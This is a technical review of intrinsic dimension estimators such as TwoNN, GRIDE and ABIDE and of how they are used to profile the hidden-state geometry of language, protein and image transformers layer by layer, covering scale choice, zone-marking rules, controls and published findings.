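At $k = 1$ the middle term disappears, leaving the TwoNN formula $N/\sum\log\mu_i$. For larger $k$ the equation has no closed-form solution, but Denti and colleagues show that the second derivative of the log-likelihood is always negative, so the log-likelihood has only one peak. A simple one-dimensional search can find it.

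The GRIDE paper suggests a parametric bootstrap for confidence intervals. The bootstrap draws $N$ artificial ratios from the fitted density, estimates $d$ from them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the estimates gives the interval.

Unlike these artificial ratios, the real ones are not independent. Two points that are much closer to each other than to their $k$-th neighbours have nearly the same neighbours at both ranks, and so nearly the same ratio. Denti and colleagues argue that this problem is milder for GRIDE than for methods that use every distance up to the farthest neighbour. In a simulation with points scattered evenly in the plane, they found a small bias at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ that shrank at larger $k$. They attribute this bias to correlated ratios.

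The intervals at large $k$ are probably still much too narrow. Binnie and colleagues argue that overlapping neighbourhoods leave roughly $N/k$ independent groups. GRIDE's neighbourhoods contain $2k$ points, so by the same argument it would have about $N/2k$. The loss from overlap would then roughly cancel the gain from steadier ratios, and GRIDE would be about as precise as TwoNN on the full sample. That is still a clear improvement on TwoNN with a single small subset.

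### Tests with added noise

Denti and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,000 points from a spiral in three dimensions, with strong noise in every coordinate. One number locates a point along the spiral, so the dimension without noise is 1.

| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 1,000 points | 2.99 | 2.81 to 3.18 |
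| TwoNN, 50 points | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE, $k = 2$ | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE, $k = 100$ | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE, $k = 250$ | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| GRIDE, $k = 750$ | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

The last estimate is almost exactly right, but these four scales don't show a plateau, because the estimate is still falling quickly between $k = 250$ and $k = 750$. At $k = 750$, each point's neighbourhood contains 1,500 others, nearly a third of the sample. Estimates for any cloud drift towards 1 as the neighbourhoods approach the size of the whole sample, so a true dimension of 1 is easy to match. The interval at $k = 250$ excludes both 1 and 3. It accounts for random error in a model with constant density, but not for noise.

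A cleaner test uses 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added at right angles to the plane. The most detailed results are in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the GRIDE paper, which measures scale as the average of $r_k$ and $r_{2k}$. With noise in one direction, the estimate was about 2.85 at a scale close to 0.01, the size of the noise. It fell to about 2.1 at a scale of 0.08 and then settled around 2. With noise in 20 directions, the estimate didn't fall to 2.2 until the scale reached about 0.2.

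The same experiment is the reason for comparing the $k$-th neighbour with the $2k$-th. The formula works for any pair of neighbours, and Denti and colleagues also tried ranks that differed by a factor of 20 or 50. With noise in one direction, those estimates reached 2.1 only at distances of 0.14 and 0.18. A factor of two gives the widest plateau, which is therefore the easiest to notice.

The decimated TwoNN estimate also fell towards 2 on this dataset, but at larger distances than the GRIDE estimate, and the smallest blocks introduced a separate bias. GRIDE does better at a comparable distance because it still uses all 50,000 points.

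Adding more neighbours to the Levina–Bickel formula is less effective against noise than using GRIDE. The formula averages over every neighbour, including the closest ones, where noise dominates, while GRIDE leaves out the distances below $r_k$. On a second noisy spiral, GRIDE reached a plateau near the true value of 1 with much smaller neighbourhoods than MacKay and Ghahramani's version of the formula needed.

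### Choosing a scale for language models

Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE to profile five language models. For each model and corpus, they estimated the dimension at a series of scales, doubling $k$ each time, and plotted the estimates against $k$ for some representative layers. They then picked one value of $k$ from a range where the curves were roughly flat and used it for every layer. For Pythia on the Pile, a mix of web text, code and books, they chose $k = 32$.

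They did this for 15 combinations of model and corpus with ordinary text, choosing $k = 32$ for eight, 64 for four, 16 for two and 128 for one. To test the choice, they halved and doubled $k$ for each model. The profiles kept their shape, and the estimates changed very little.

This makes it unlikely that the profiles depend on the exact choice of $k$, but the distances it tests vary much less than $k$ does. In an evenly filled ten-dimensional cloud, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is proportional to $k^{1/10}$, so doubling $k$ increases the distance by only 7%, and the 256th neighbour is about 1.7 times as far away as the nearest one. In the Gaussian test with noise in one direction, the distance had to increase eightfold for the estimate to fall from 2.85 to 2.1. If the hidden states contain noise larger than the distances GRIDE can reach with 10,000 texts, the estimate may stay flat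 throughout and still include the noisy directions.

Using one $k$ for all layers ensures that changes in a profile do not come from changes in scale, but some layers may have their plateau at a different $k$. The chosen $k$ also differs between experiments. For text with its words shuffled, Cheng and colleagues used values from 8 to 256. For the model OLMo on Bookcorpus, a collection of novels, they used 32 for ordinary text and 8 for shuffled text. For Pythia on WikiText, they used 32 late in training and 4 at an early checkpoint. A difference in estimated dimension between two such conditions could come partly from the difference in scale. Also plotting both conditions at a common $k$ would show how much.

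Researchers who choose a plateau by eye have no rule for how flat or how long it must be, so two of them could read the same curves differently. The confidence interval at the chosen $k$ does not include the uncertainty in choosing that $k$. A falling curve is especially hard to read because noise at short range and edges at long range both make the estimate fall as $k$ increases. Some datasets may have no plateau.

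### Choosing a neighbourhood for each point

*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice by eye with a statistical test. Its method, ABIDE, gives each point the largest neighbourhood in which the density looks constant, so a point in the middle of a broad cluster may get a larger neighbourhood than one near an edge.

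The method starts with the TwoNN estimate. For each point, it compares the density around the point with the density around its next neighbour, and expands the neighbourhood until the two differ significantly. Calculating a density requires the volume of a ball, which depends on the dimension, so the method uses its current estimate of $d$.

The method then estimates $d$ again using two balls around each point. The larger ball reaches the edge of the point's neighbourhood, and the smaller has $\tau$ times its radius, where $\tau < 1$. In $d$ dimensions, the smaller ball should hold a fraction $\tau^d$ of the points in the larger one. For example, if halving the radius leaves an eighth of the points, the dimension is 3. The new estimate changes the volumes, which change the neighbourhoods, so the method repeats both steps until the estimate settles. Di Noia and colleagues report that five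 rounds are often enough.

One example uses 1,000 points along a sine curve with a little noise. TwoNN gives a dimension of about 2. Neighbourhoods chosen using that estimate are large enough to reach beyond some of the noise, and the next estimate is about 1.3. At this lower dimension, the density looks constant over longer stretches of the curve, so the neighbourhoods grow again and the estimate approaches 1.

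ABIDE is most useful when there is no plateau. On 3,823 small images of handwritten digits, Di Noia and colleagues found no plateau when they fixed either the radius or the number of neighbours. ABIDE lowered the TwoNN estimate from 10.43 to 8.05. The true dimension of those images is unknown, but it is 2 for another of their datasets, which has 20,000 points spread unevenly over a Möbius strip, with noise in 20 dimensions. ABIDE's estimate there was fairly close, at 2.35. Their test of the model's fit gave a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, low enough to clearly reject the model by ordinary standards. But they treat the p-value as a relative measure, and it was many orders of magnitude higher than with neighbourhoods of one fixed size.

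ABIDE still requires the researcher to choose the significance level of the density test, which Di Noia and colleagues set at 0.01. A lower level allows larger neighbourhoods, which protects better against noise but can bias the estimate when the data are clean. But the researcher can fix the level before seeing any profile and apply the same rule to every layer, which is harder to do when choosing neighbourhood sizes by eye. The sizes would then vary from layer to layer, so the profile should come with a plot of them. In ABIDE, the size is $k^*$, the rank of the farthest neighbour, so a $k^*$ of 64 reaches as far as GRIDE at $k = 32$.

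### When TwoNN and GRIDE agree

If TwoNN and GRIDE give similar estimates for a layer, the result is stable over the range of distances between them, so noise only at the scale of the nearest neighbours is less likely to have inflated the TwoNN estimate. If TwoNN gives a much higher value than GRIDE, that kind of noise is a plausible cause, although edges of the data can produce the same pattern.

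Agreement between TwoNN and GRIDE at larger scales is only limited evidence that the estimated dimension is correct. TwoNN is GRIDE at $k = 1$, so both assume that points are scattered independently with a locally constant density, and both estimate the same $d$ from the same distances. If those assumptions fail in the same way at every scale in the range, the estimates can agree and all be wrong.

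In the 50-dimensional ball with 5,000 points, for example, the earlier calculation gave a TwoNN estimate of about 34 for a point on the surface. Extending the calculation to more distant neighbours gives roughly 29 at $k = 16$, 28 at $k = 32$ and 27 at $k = 64$. These estimates change so little as $k$ doubles that, on a plot of real data, they could easily be mistaken for a plateau, even though they are more than 20 dimensions too low.

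An estimator that uses other information would be a more independent check. Denti and colleagues found that GRIDE and TwoNN gave similar results to the angle-based DANCo on three real datasets of speech and images. This comparison is limited because DANCo also assumes that points are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods.

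## Measuring a profile layer by layer and marking its zones

An ID profile comes from running the same estimator on every layer's vectors for the same texts. The steps below use Cheng and colleagues' settings as an example.

1. Sample the texts. They drew five non-overlapping samples of 10,000 sequences from each of three corpora (Bookcorpus, the Pile and WikiText). Each sequence is 20 words long and may stop in the middle of a sentence.
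2. Run the model on every sequence, with its weights fixed, and read the residual stream after each layer.
3. Store one vector per text per layer. They kept the last-token representation, which gives each layer a table of 10,000 rows and 4096 columns.
4. Remove duplicate rows, compute the distances between the remaining points, and find each point's nearest neighbours. TwoNN needs two of them and GRIDE needs $2k$.
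5. Estimate each layer's ID from the neighbour ratios, using one value of $k$ for all layers.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the other samples.
7. Plot the mean estimate against layer, with the spread between samples as an error band.

The measurements require modest computing resources. A model with 32 layers produces 33 tables per sample, counting the embeddings that enter the first layer. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these tables take up 5.4 gigabytes, so the fifteen samples for one model take up about 81 gigabytes. On a cluster with NVIDIA A30 GPUs, Cheng and colleagues took a few hours to extract the vectors for each model and corpus, and about half an hour to estimate the ID. Doubling the number of texts doubles the storage and the model's running time but quadruples the number of distances, which is already about 50 million per layer.

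Two mistakes are easy to make in steps 3 and 4. The first is assuming that the final position holds the text's last token. It may hold a padding token, because software often pads the shorter sequences in a batch to a common length. The second is computing the distances in less than 32-bit precision, which is too coarse because in high dimensions the second neighbour is only a few percent farther away than the first.

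### Where to read the activation

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can record either the stream after the addition or the output alone. Cheng and colleagues recorded the stream after both blocks in a layer had added their outputs. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, recorded both the stream and the MLP's output. Their study covered 28 open models and mostly used multiple-choice questions. The ID of the MLP output typically rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell clearly. The ID of the residual stream changed more smoothly and was closer to monotonic. This difference is one of degree, because they also describe a hump in the residual stream of Pythia models doing arithmetic.

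The two profiles can differ because the ID of an MLP's output does not determine the ID of the residual stream after that output is added. If an MLP added the same vector to every text, its output would be a single point with dimension 0, but the residual stream would keep its shape and therefore its ID. An MLP's output can also vary in many directions but only by small amounts. If two texts are 100 apart in the residual stream and their MLP outputs are 2 apart, adding the outputs changes the distance by at most 2. A sharp peak in the MLP output's ID is therefore only weak evidence for a peak in the residual stream's ID, even in the same model.

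*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers trained on proteins and images, reading the vectors after the first normalisation in each layer. It reports that reading them after the attention or MLP blocks instead made no quantitative difference to the profiles. This fits the contrast in language models if both readings come from the residual stream, half a layer apart.

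The last stored vector often needs separate treatment. After the final layer, a language model normalises the residual stream, then multiplies it by an output matrix to score each possible next token. For many models, including Llama and Pythia, the HuggingFace software that Cheng and colleagues used applies this normalisation to the last vector before storing it, but not to the earlier ones. LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.

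The final LayerNorm can change which points are neighbours. Two vectors that point in the same direction and have lengths 10 and 20 are 10 apart before LayerNorm and identical after it. The learned factors also stretch some coordinates more than others. A jump or drop at the end of a profile may therefore come from the normalisation and not from the last layer. To check, a researcher can multiply the last stored vector by the output matrix. If the result matches the model's scores, the vector has already been normalised, and the researcher should either leave that point out or record the stream directly after the last layer. The profiles of Valeriani and colleagues don't mix normalised and unnormalised vectors, because every point comes after a normalisation, although each layer has its own learned factors.

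The embeddings at the start of a profile come from a finite table, so many of the points coincide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the embeddings out when they divided their models into zones in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*. In a 12-layer model, TwoNN gave a dimension of 0.19 for the embeddings and 2.09 after the first layer.

### Last token, average or single tokens

Cheng et al. and Joshi et al. both use the last token's vector. Valeriani et al. average over all the tokens, so that proteins of different lengths have vectors of the same size. For images, averaging also greatly reduces computation, because keeping every token separate would have required 524,288 coordinates for each of 90,000 images. They tested averaging on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that it lowered the ID but kept the basic shape of the profile. Because this test used images and compared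 averages with the full set of token vectors, it doesn't show that averages and last tokens give the same profile, particularly for text.

Averaging over tokens can raise the dimension. Points on a circle have dimension 1, but the midpoints of pairs of them fill the disc, which has dimension 2. In real models, averaging probably lowers the estimate because differences between tokens partly cancel. In a left-to-right model, it also combines hidden states with very different amounts of context.

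Wang and colleagues treat individual tokens as the points, so their profile describes a population of tokens rather than texts. They collected 20,000 tokens from texts of up to 2,048 tokens and kept 5,000 of them at random. These points are less independent than points from 5,000 separate texts would be, because the 20,000 tokens could come from as few as ten texts.

| Study | Where they read the vector | One point is | Points per layer | Estimator |
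|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Residual stream after each layer | Last token of a text | 10,000 | GRIDE, with $k$ chosen for each model and corpus |
| Joshi and colleagues | MLP output and residual stream | Last token of a prompt | 872 to 7,600 for the multiple-choice datasets | TwoNN, GRIDE at $k = 20$, Levina–Bickel |
| Valeriani and colleagues | After each layer's first normalisation | Average over tokens | 25,299 proteins or 90,000 images | TwoNN |
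| Wang and colleagues | Between layers | One token | 5,000 | TwoNN |

These differences make it unsafe to compare peak heights across studies. Even within Joshi and colleagues' study, the same $k$ covers different shares of different datasets. At $k = 20$, GRIDE uses neighbours up to the 40th, which is nearly 5% of their smallest multiple-choice dataset but about 0.5% of the largest.

### Rules for marking the zones

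In a smooth profile with one hump, the expansion zone, the ID peak and the compression zone are easy to see, but their boundaries depend on a convention. Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the closest inflection point after the maximum, where the curve's descent starts to slow. They begin it at the last layer before the maximum whose ID estimate is at least as high as the one at the end point. Taken literally, that would nearly always be the layer just before the maximum. It makes more sense to read the rule as walking back from the maximum and stopping at the last layer before the estimate drops below its value at the end point.

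Here is an invented profile with twelve layers. The second difference at a layer is the sum of its two neighbours' values minus twice its own. It is negative where the curve bends downwards and positive where it bends upwards.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 19 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
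| Second difference | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The maximum is at layer 7. After it, the second difference changes sign between layers 8 and 9, so the inflection point lies between them. If we take layer 9 as the end of the peak, the value to match is 19. Before the maximum, layers 5 and 6 reach that value but layer 4 does not, so the peak covers layers 5 to 9, the expansion zone covers layers 1 to 4, and the compression zone covers layers 10 to 12. If we take layer 8 as the end instead, the value to match is 23 and the peak shrinks to layers 6 to 8. A study that uses this rule should state how it rounds the inflection point.

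In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Wang and colleagues wanted to give some layers experts with more capacity. They chose those layers with a different rule, cutting the profile at a point where every earlier estimate is below every later one.

Several cuts usually satisfy this condition. In their 12-layer model, the estimates rise through 2.1, 3.8, 5.6, 7.6 and 10.4 to a maximum of 14.1, then fall to 10.0 at the final layer. A cut after any of the first four layers works, and they chose the fourth. In their 16-layer model, a cut after any of the first five works, and they chose the fifth. A cut after the sixth fails only because that layer's estimate, 10.452, is higher than the final layer's 10.446. With 5,000 points, the standard error for estimates of this size is about 0.15, so another sample could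 easily change which cut is the latest possible.

They also tested how much the exact boundary matters by retraining the 12-layer model with the cut moved by one layer. Its loss, or prediction error, on held-out text rose from 2.2234 to 2.2253 with the earlier cut and 2.2242 with the later one. Across five training runs of a baseline model with the same settings, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0012, so these differences are close to ordinary variation. The cut is useful for separating a low early section from the rest, but it doesn't separate the peak from the compression zone. On the invented profile, the latest valid cut comes after layer 2, well before the peak begins under the inflection rule.

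A simpler option is to define the peak as every layer whose estimate is at least a fixed share of the maximum. At 80%, the peak in the invented example covers layers 5 to 8. This rule needs no second differences, but the estimator's bias can move its boundaries. If true dimensions of 50 and 30 give estimates of 34 and 23, the layer with the smaller dimension rises from 60% of the maximum to 68%, and a cut-off between those values would wrongly include it. The inflection point can shift for the same reason. The position of the maximum and the cut used by Wang and colleagues depend only on the order of the estimates, so the bias doesn't affect them as long as it preserves that order.

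### Flat tops, two peaks and small rises

The inflection rule can fail on a flat top because very small fluctuations can change the sign of the second difference. In the profile 10, 15, 21, 25.0, 25.3, 25.1, 25.0, 25.2, 24.8, 20, 16, 14, the top clearly covers layers 4 to 9. However, the maximum is at layer 5, and the second difference is already positive at layer 6, by 0.1, so the rule ends the peak there. It also begins the peak at layer 5, because layer 4 is 0.1 lower than layer 6. The 80% rule includes layers 3 to 9, since the 21 at layer 3 just passes, and a 90% rule gives layers 4 to 9. One fix for the inflection rule is to ignore any bend smaller than the variation between samples.

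When a profile has two peaks of nearly equal height, a small error can move the maximum from one to the other. In the profile 8, 14, 20, 24, 21, 17, 16, 18, 22, 24.1, 19, 14, the inflection rule marks layers 9 to 11 as the peak. Raising layer 4 from 24 to 24.2 moves the marked peak to layers 3 to 6. This can happen in real models. Cheng and colleagues found that OLMo's second peak was as high as its first, and a preliminary analysis by Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in Llama 2 70B. It is safer to mark every peak that rises above the valleys beside it by more than the spread between samples.

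The compression zone should end at the first valley after the peak, or where a plateau begins, because the estimate does not always keep falling. In protein models, Valeriani and colleagues found a long plateau after the peak and then a final rise, both of which would be included if every layer after the peak counted as compression.

A very small rise may be noise rather than a peak. Even when the true profile is flat, the highest and lowest of twelve estimates will differ by about 1.0 on average if their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. A rise of that size in a single sample is therefore no evidence of an expansion zone.

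Comparing the rise with the spread of a single layer's estimates can be too strict. All the layers process the same texts, so a sample with unusually varied texts may raise the whole curve. If the estimate rises from 11.0 to 11.5 in one sample and from 12.0 to 12.4 in another, the samples differ by about 1 at both layers but show nearly the same rise. It is better to calculate the rise within each sample and compare the five results. To avoid picking out a chance maximum, a researcher can choose the peak layer from one sample and measure the rise in the other four.

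This test should be run separately on each corpus. The error bands in Cheng and colleagues' main profiles cover five samples from each of three corpora, so they include differences between kinds of text as well as sampling error. Even within one corpus, agreement between samples rules out random error but not bias.

### Controls

Four controls help show where a profile's shape comes from. One is to shuffle the words. Cheng and colleagues made 20-word sequences from shuffled corpora, which keep the frequency of each word but lose the grammar and meaning. If shuffled text produces the same peak, the peak does not depend on the model processing coherent sentences. The ordinary and shuffled profiles should use the same $k$.

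An untrained model with the same architecture can serve as a control. Its weights are random, so any hump in its profile does not come from learning. An early checkpoint is a weaker control because the model has already had some training. Cheng and colleagues list a choice of $k$ for Pythia checkpoints starting at step 512 of 143,000. Valeriani and colleagues include step 0 for one protein model and one image model.

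Repeating the measurement with a second estimator tests whether the profile's shape depends on the method. Joshi and colleagues compared TwoNN and GRIDE with the Levina–Bickel estimator, which they averaged over neighbourhoods of 12 to 24 points. All three can share the same errors, so a better second estimator is one such as DANCo, which uses angles as well as distances. The important check is whether the two methods give their highest estimates at the same layers, since their absolute values may differ for many reasons.

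The last control is the linear effective dimension, calculated from the same tables. It doesn't use nearest neighbours, so it avoids the biases that TwoNN and GRIDE share. If the ID rises while the linear dimension stays the same, the points may be filling the same linear directions in a more complicated way. If both rise, the layer may also be spreading the texts over more linear directions. The sample must be large enough, because the number of principal components cannot exceed the number of points minus one. With 872 prompts the limit is 871, below the linear dimension on the order of a thousand that Lee and colleagues found in Pythia models.

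## The profiles found in trained transformers

Researchers found the rise and fall in image classifiers before they looked for it in transformers. In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and three colleagues estimated the ID at each layer of convolutional networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The estimates rose and then fell with depth, a shape later papers call the hunchback. Valeriani and colleagues, who include Ansuini, add that the ID at the output of those networks was between 13 and 24 and correlated with the network's accuracy. Unlike a transformer, whose layers all have the same width, a convolutional network can have layers with anywhere from about ten thousand to a million coordinates, so changes in width might account for some of the hump.

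### Proteins and images

Valeriani and colleagues profiled two families of transformers in 2023. ESM-2 models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein sequence, and Image GPT (iGPT) models learn to predict an image one pixel at a time. Neither task requires labels for the proteins or images, so there is no obvious reason to expect these networks to behave like classifiers.

The ESM-2 profile has three phases. In roughly the first third of the layers, the ID climbs to a peak and drops again. The peak is about 20 in the 35-million-parameter model, 25 in the 650-million model and 32 in the 3-billion model. The ID then stays between 5 and 7 for more than half of the network, and in the last layers it rises back towards its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this final rise to the training task, which requires the model to recover particular missing amino acids at the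 end. Four other protein models (ESM-1b, ESM-1v, ProtBert and ProtT5-XL) showed the same three phases.

An earlier TwoNN study of protein families gives some outside support for the low values after the peak. It measured distances directly between sequences, without a neural network, and found dimensions between 6 and 12.

In iGPT, the intrinsic dimension (ID) first peaks at about 25 in the smallest model (76 million parameters), 28 in the middle one (455 million) and 32 in the largest (1.4 billion). The smallest model has only this one peak. In the other two, the ID then falls to about 22 at a relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of 0.3 to 0.4, rises slowly to a second, lower peak near the end, and returns to about its value at the input. The compression is much milder than in ESM-2, where the ID of the largest model drops from 32 to about 6.

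All these figures come from random quarters of the data, about 6,300 proteins or 22,500 images at a time. Valeriani and colleagues chose this scale because the TwoNN estimate changed least between half and an eighth of the dataset. They also found that the density around each point stays roughly constant out to the sixth neighbour on average, while TwoNN needs it to be constant only out to the second. If they ran that test on the full dataset, the margin is smaller than it appears, because the second neighbour in a random quarter is typically about the eighth in the whole.

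### Language models

Valeriani and colleagues also tested two language models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. GPT-2 XL's profile had no second peak like iGPT's. Llama 2 70B's profile had three peaks, with the first valley at a relative depth of 0.3. Valeriani and colleagues called this work preliminary, and one dataset is not enough to establish what a language model's profile usually looks like.

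A year later, Cheng and colleagues studied intrinsic dimension more fully in OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five models have a clear peak. It starts around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and is mostly over by layer 20 in every model except OPT, where it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. Pythia and OPT have the highest peaks.

The cause of OPT's late peak is unknown. Of the five models, only OPT uses absolute position embeddings, which add a position-specific vector to each token's embedding at the input, and only OPT uses the older ReLU activation function in its MLP blocks. But the models differ in their training data too, so comparing them cannot identify the cause.

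The peak does not depend on the very short sequences in the main experiment. Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurements for Pythia and OPT on the Pile with 128-token sequences and got very similar results.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with TwoNN. It used 50,000 sequences of 100 words from WikiText, in five samples of 10,000, and tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of all six models. This is a fairly strong replication, because three of the models (Gemma, Qwen and the newer, larger OLMo) were not in the earlier study, and the estimator and text length also changed. However, the two studies share some authors and both use the last token.

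Smaller models show the same rise and fall. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, profiled two models each from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 individual tokens from WikiText passages per layer. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, always in the middle layers. Mabrok calls this rise and fall an hourglass.

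Mabrok also used the Levina–Bickel estimator, which gave peaks between 23.1 and 29.8, 20% to 39% higher than TwoNN's. Its estimates fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 at the last layer, so the drop after the peak is large in every model.

The two estimators disagreed most at layer 0, which holds the embeddings before any block has changed them. Mabrok attributes the inflated Levina–Bickel estimate there to the nearly uniform spread of the embedding vectors. In Wang and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, TwoNN gave a dimension close to 0 for the embeddings. Both studies exclude layer 0 when locating the peak. A change between layers 0 and 1 is poor evidence of expansion or compression, because the estimate at layer 0 may not describe a surface at all.

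Wang and colleagues' profiles, from October 2026, peak later than most. The estimated dimension reaches 14.1 at layer 7 of 12 in their 3.4-billion-parameter model and 15.0 at layer 9 of 16 in their 8-billion-parameter model. It then falls at every layer in both models, ending at about 10.

Cheng and colleagues report peaks as ranges of layers, which are hard to compare with a maximum alone, but their inflection rule also works on Wang and colleagues' published values. It puts the peak at layers 7 to 9 in the smaller model (relative depth 0.58 to 0.75) and layers 9 to 11 in the larger (0.56 to 0.69). With a little more tolerance for sampling error, each peak would start one layer earlier, halfway through the network. In four of Cheng and colleagues' models, the peak starts earlier still, about a fifth of the way through.

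| Study | Models | Data | Estimator | Peak ID | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 35M, 650M, 3B | Proteins from ProteinNet | TwoNN | 20, 25, 32 | First third |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT 76M, 455M, 1.4B | ImageNet images | TwoNN | 25, 28, 32 | Before 0.4 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Film-review sentences | TwoNN | Three peaks, heights only plotted | First peak before 0.3 |
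| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, Pythia-6.9B | Bookcorpus, the Pile, WikiText | GRIDE | Order of ten | About 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Bookcorpus, the Pile, WikiText | GRIDE | Order of ten | About 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Baroni and colleagues | Six models, 7B to 14B | WikiText, 100 words | TwoNN | Far below $D$, heights only plotted | Middle layers |
| Mabrok | GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, 124M to 1.5B | WikiText, single tokens | TwoNN | 19.2 to 22.1 | Middle layers |
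| Wang and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts, 3.4B and 8B | Held-out text, single tokens | TwoNN | 14.1 and 15.0 | 0.58 and 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues found lower peaks than Mabrok, although both applied TwoNN to single tokens and Wang and colleagues' models are larger. The two studies used different models, texts, numbers of tokens and line-fitting methods, so the gap is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in particular. The later peak is also weak evidence for the same reason, although no known bias of the estimator obviously produces a shift that large.

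### Shuffled text

When Cheng and colleagues ran the models on text with its words shuffled, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. In the middle layers it was well below the estimate for ordinary text, and it varied very little between samples. Shuffling doesn't change word frequencies, so those frequencies alone can't explain the hump.

Cheng and colleagues usually chose different values of $k$ for ordinary and shuffled text, but for OPT and Pythia on Bookcorpus they used the same value for both (16 for OPT and 32 for Pythia). The peak was still significantly higher for ordinary text, so the choice of $k$ can't explain the difference in these two cases.

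Shuffling removes both grammar and meaning, so we can't tell from this control which of them the peak depends on. It also makes the next word nearly impossible to predict. Cheng and colleagues take the result as a sign that the peak reflects meaningful linguistic processing, but that interpretation needs support from other kinds of experiment.

### How the profile develops during training

The profile of the largest iGPT model is flat before training. Valeriani and colleagues found that the first peak had appeared by step 130,000 of a million, the first checkpoint they examined after training began. The valley deepened afterwards, and the second peak emerged later still.

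Expansion also came before compression when the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model was trained. By step 10,000 of 500,000, the curve already had a peak in the early layers, but the rest looked much as it had before training. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the estimates after the peak fell substantially, and those for the last layers began to rise towards the input's value. After that, the peak grew slightly and the low region fell a little further.

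Cheng and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000, the end of training. Over training, the estimates grew at all layers and the profile became more sharply peaked. They conclude that untrained models have no peak, although the earliest model they examined had already trained for 512 steps. The flat iGPT profile at step 0 is a cleaner control because that model is untrained, but iGPT is trained on images.

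Part of the growth in Pythia could come from the smaller $k$ used at step 512 for the Pile and WikiText. The Bookcorpus profiles alone would be the best test of this, because $k$ was 32 throughout.

Training had a different effect on the 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues measured a separate training run at five checkpoints. A selection of layers is enough to show the pattern:

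| Layer | Step 2,000 | Step 4,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The peak in intrinsic dimension is highest at step 4,000, then falls by about 1.5 while staying at layer 10. With 5,000 tokens per layer, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. Meanwhile, intrinsic dimension rises slightly in the early layers and falls throughout in the last layer.

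These later steps look more like ESM-2 and iGPT, where the layers after the peak compress late in training, than like Pythia, where the intrinsic dimension keeps growing at every layer. But the peak did not shrink in ESM-2 or iGPT. The Pythia measurements use the last token and larger neighbourhoods, while the mixture-of-experts measurements use tokens from all positions and two neighbours. Running both procedures on the same checkpoints would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the measurements.

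The profiles of all four models had most of their final shape well before training ended, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a short trial run is enough to decide which layers should get larger experts. The heights are less stable. The separate run ended with a peak of 12.8, compared with 15.0 in their main 8-billion-parameter model.

### Model size

Model size has its clearest effect in ESM-2. On the same proteins, the peak intrinsic dimension rises from 20 to 32 as the model grows from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, while the estimate after the peak stays between 5 and 7. Larger models therefore expand the data more and then compress it to about the same dimension.

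The iGPT peaks also rise with model size, but image resolution increases too, from 32 × 32 pixels in the smallest model to 48 × 48 in the middle one and 64 × 64 in the largest. The higher peaks could therefore come partly from the extra detail in the images.

Pythia's peak intrinsic dimension also grows with model size. Cheng and colleagues compared versions with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on WikiText and found profiles of similar shape. The peak rose much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion. They used $k = 32$ for the two smaller models and $k = 16$ for the largest, but their earlier test suggests that halving $k$ makes little difference.

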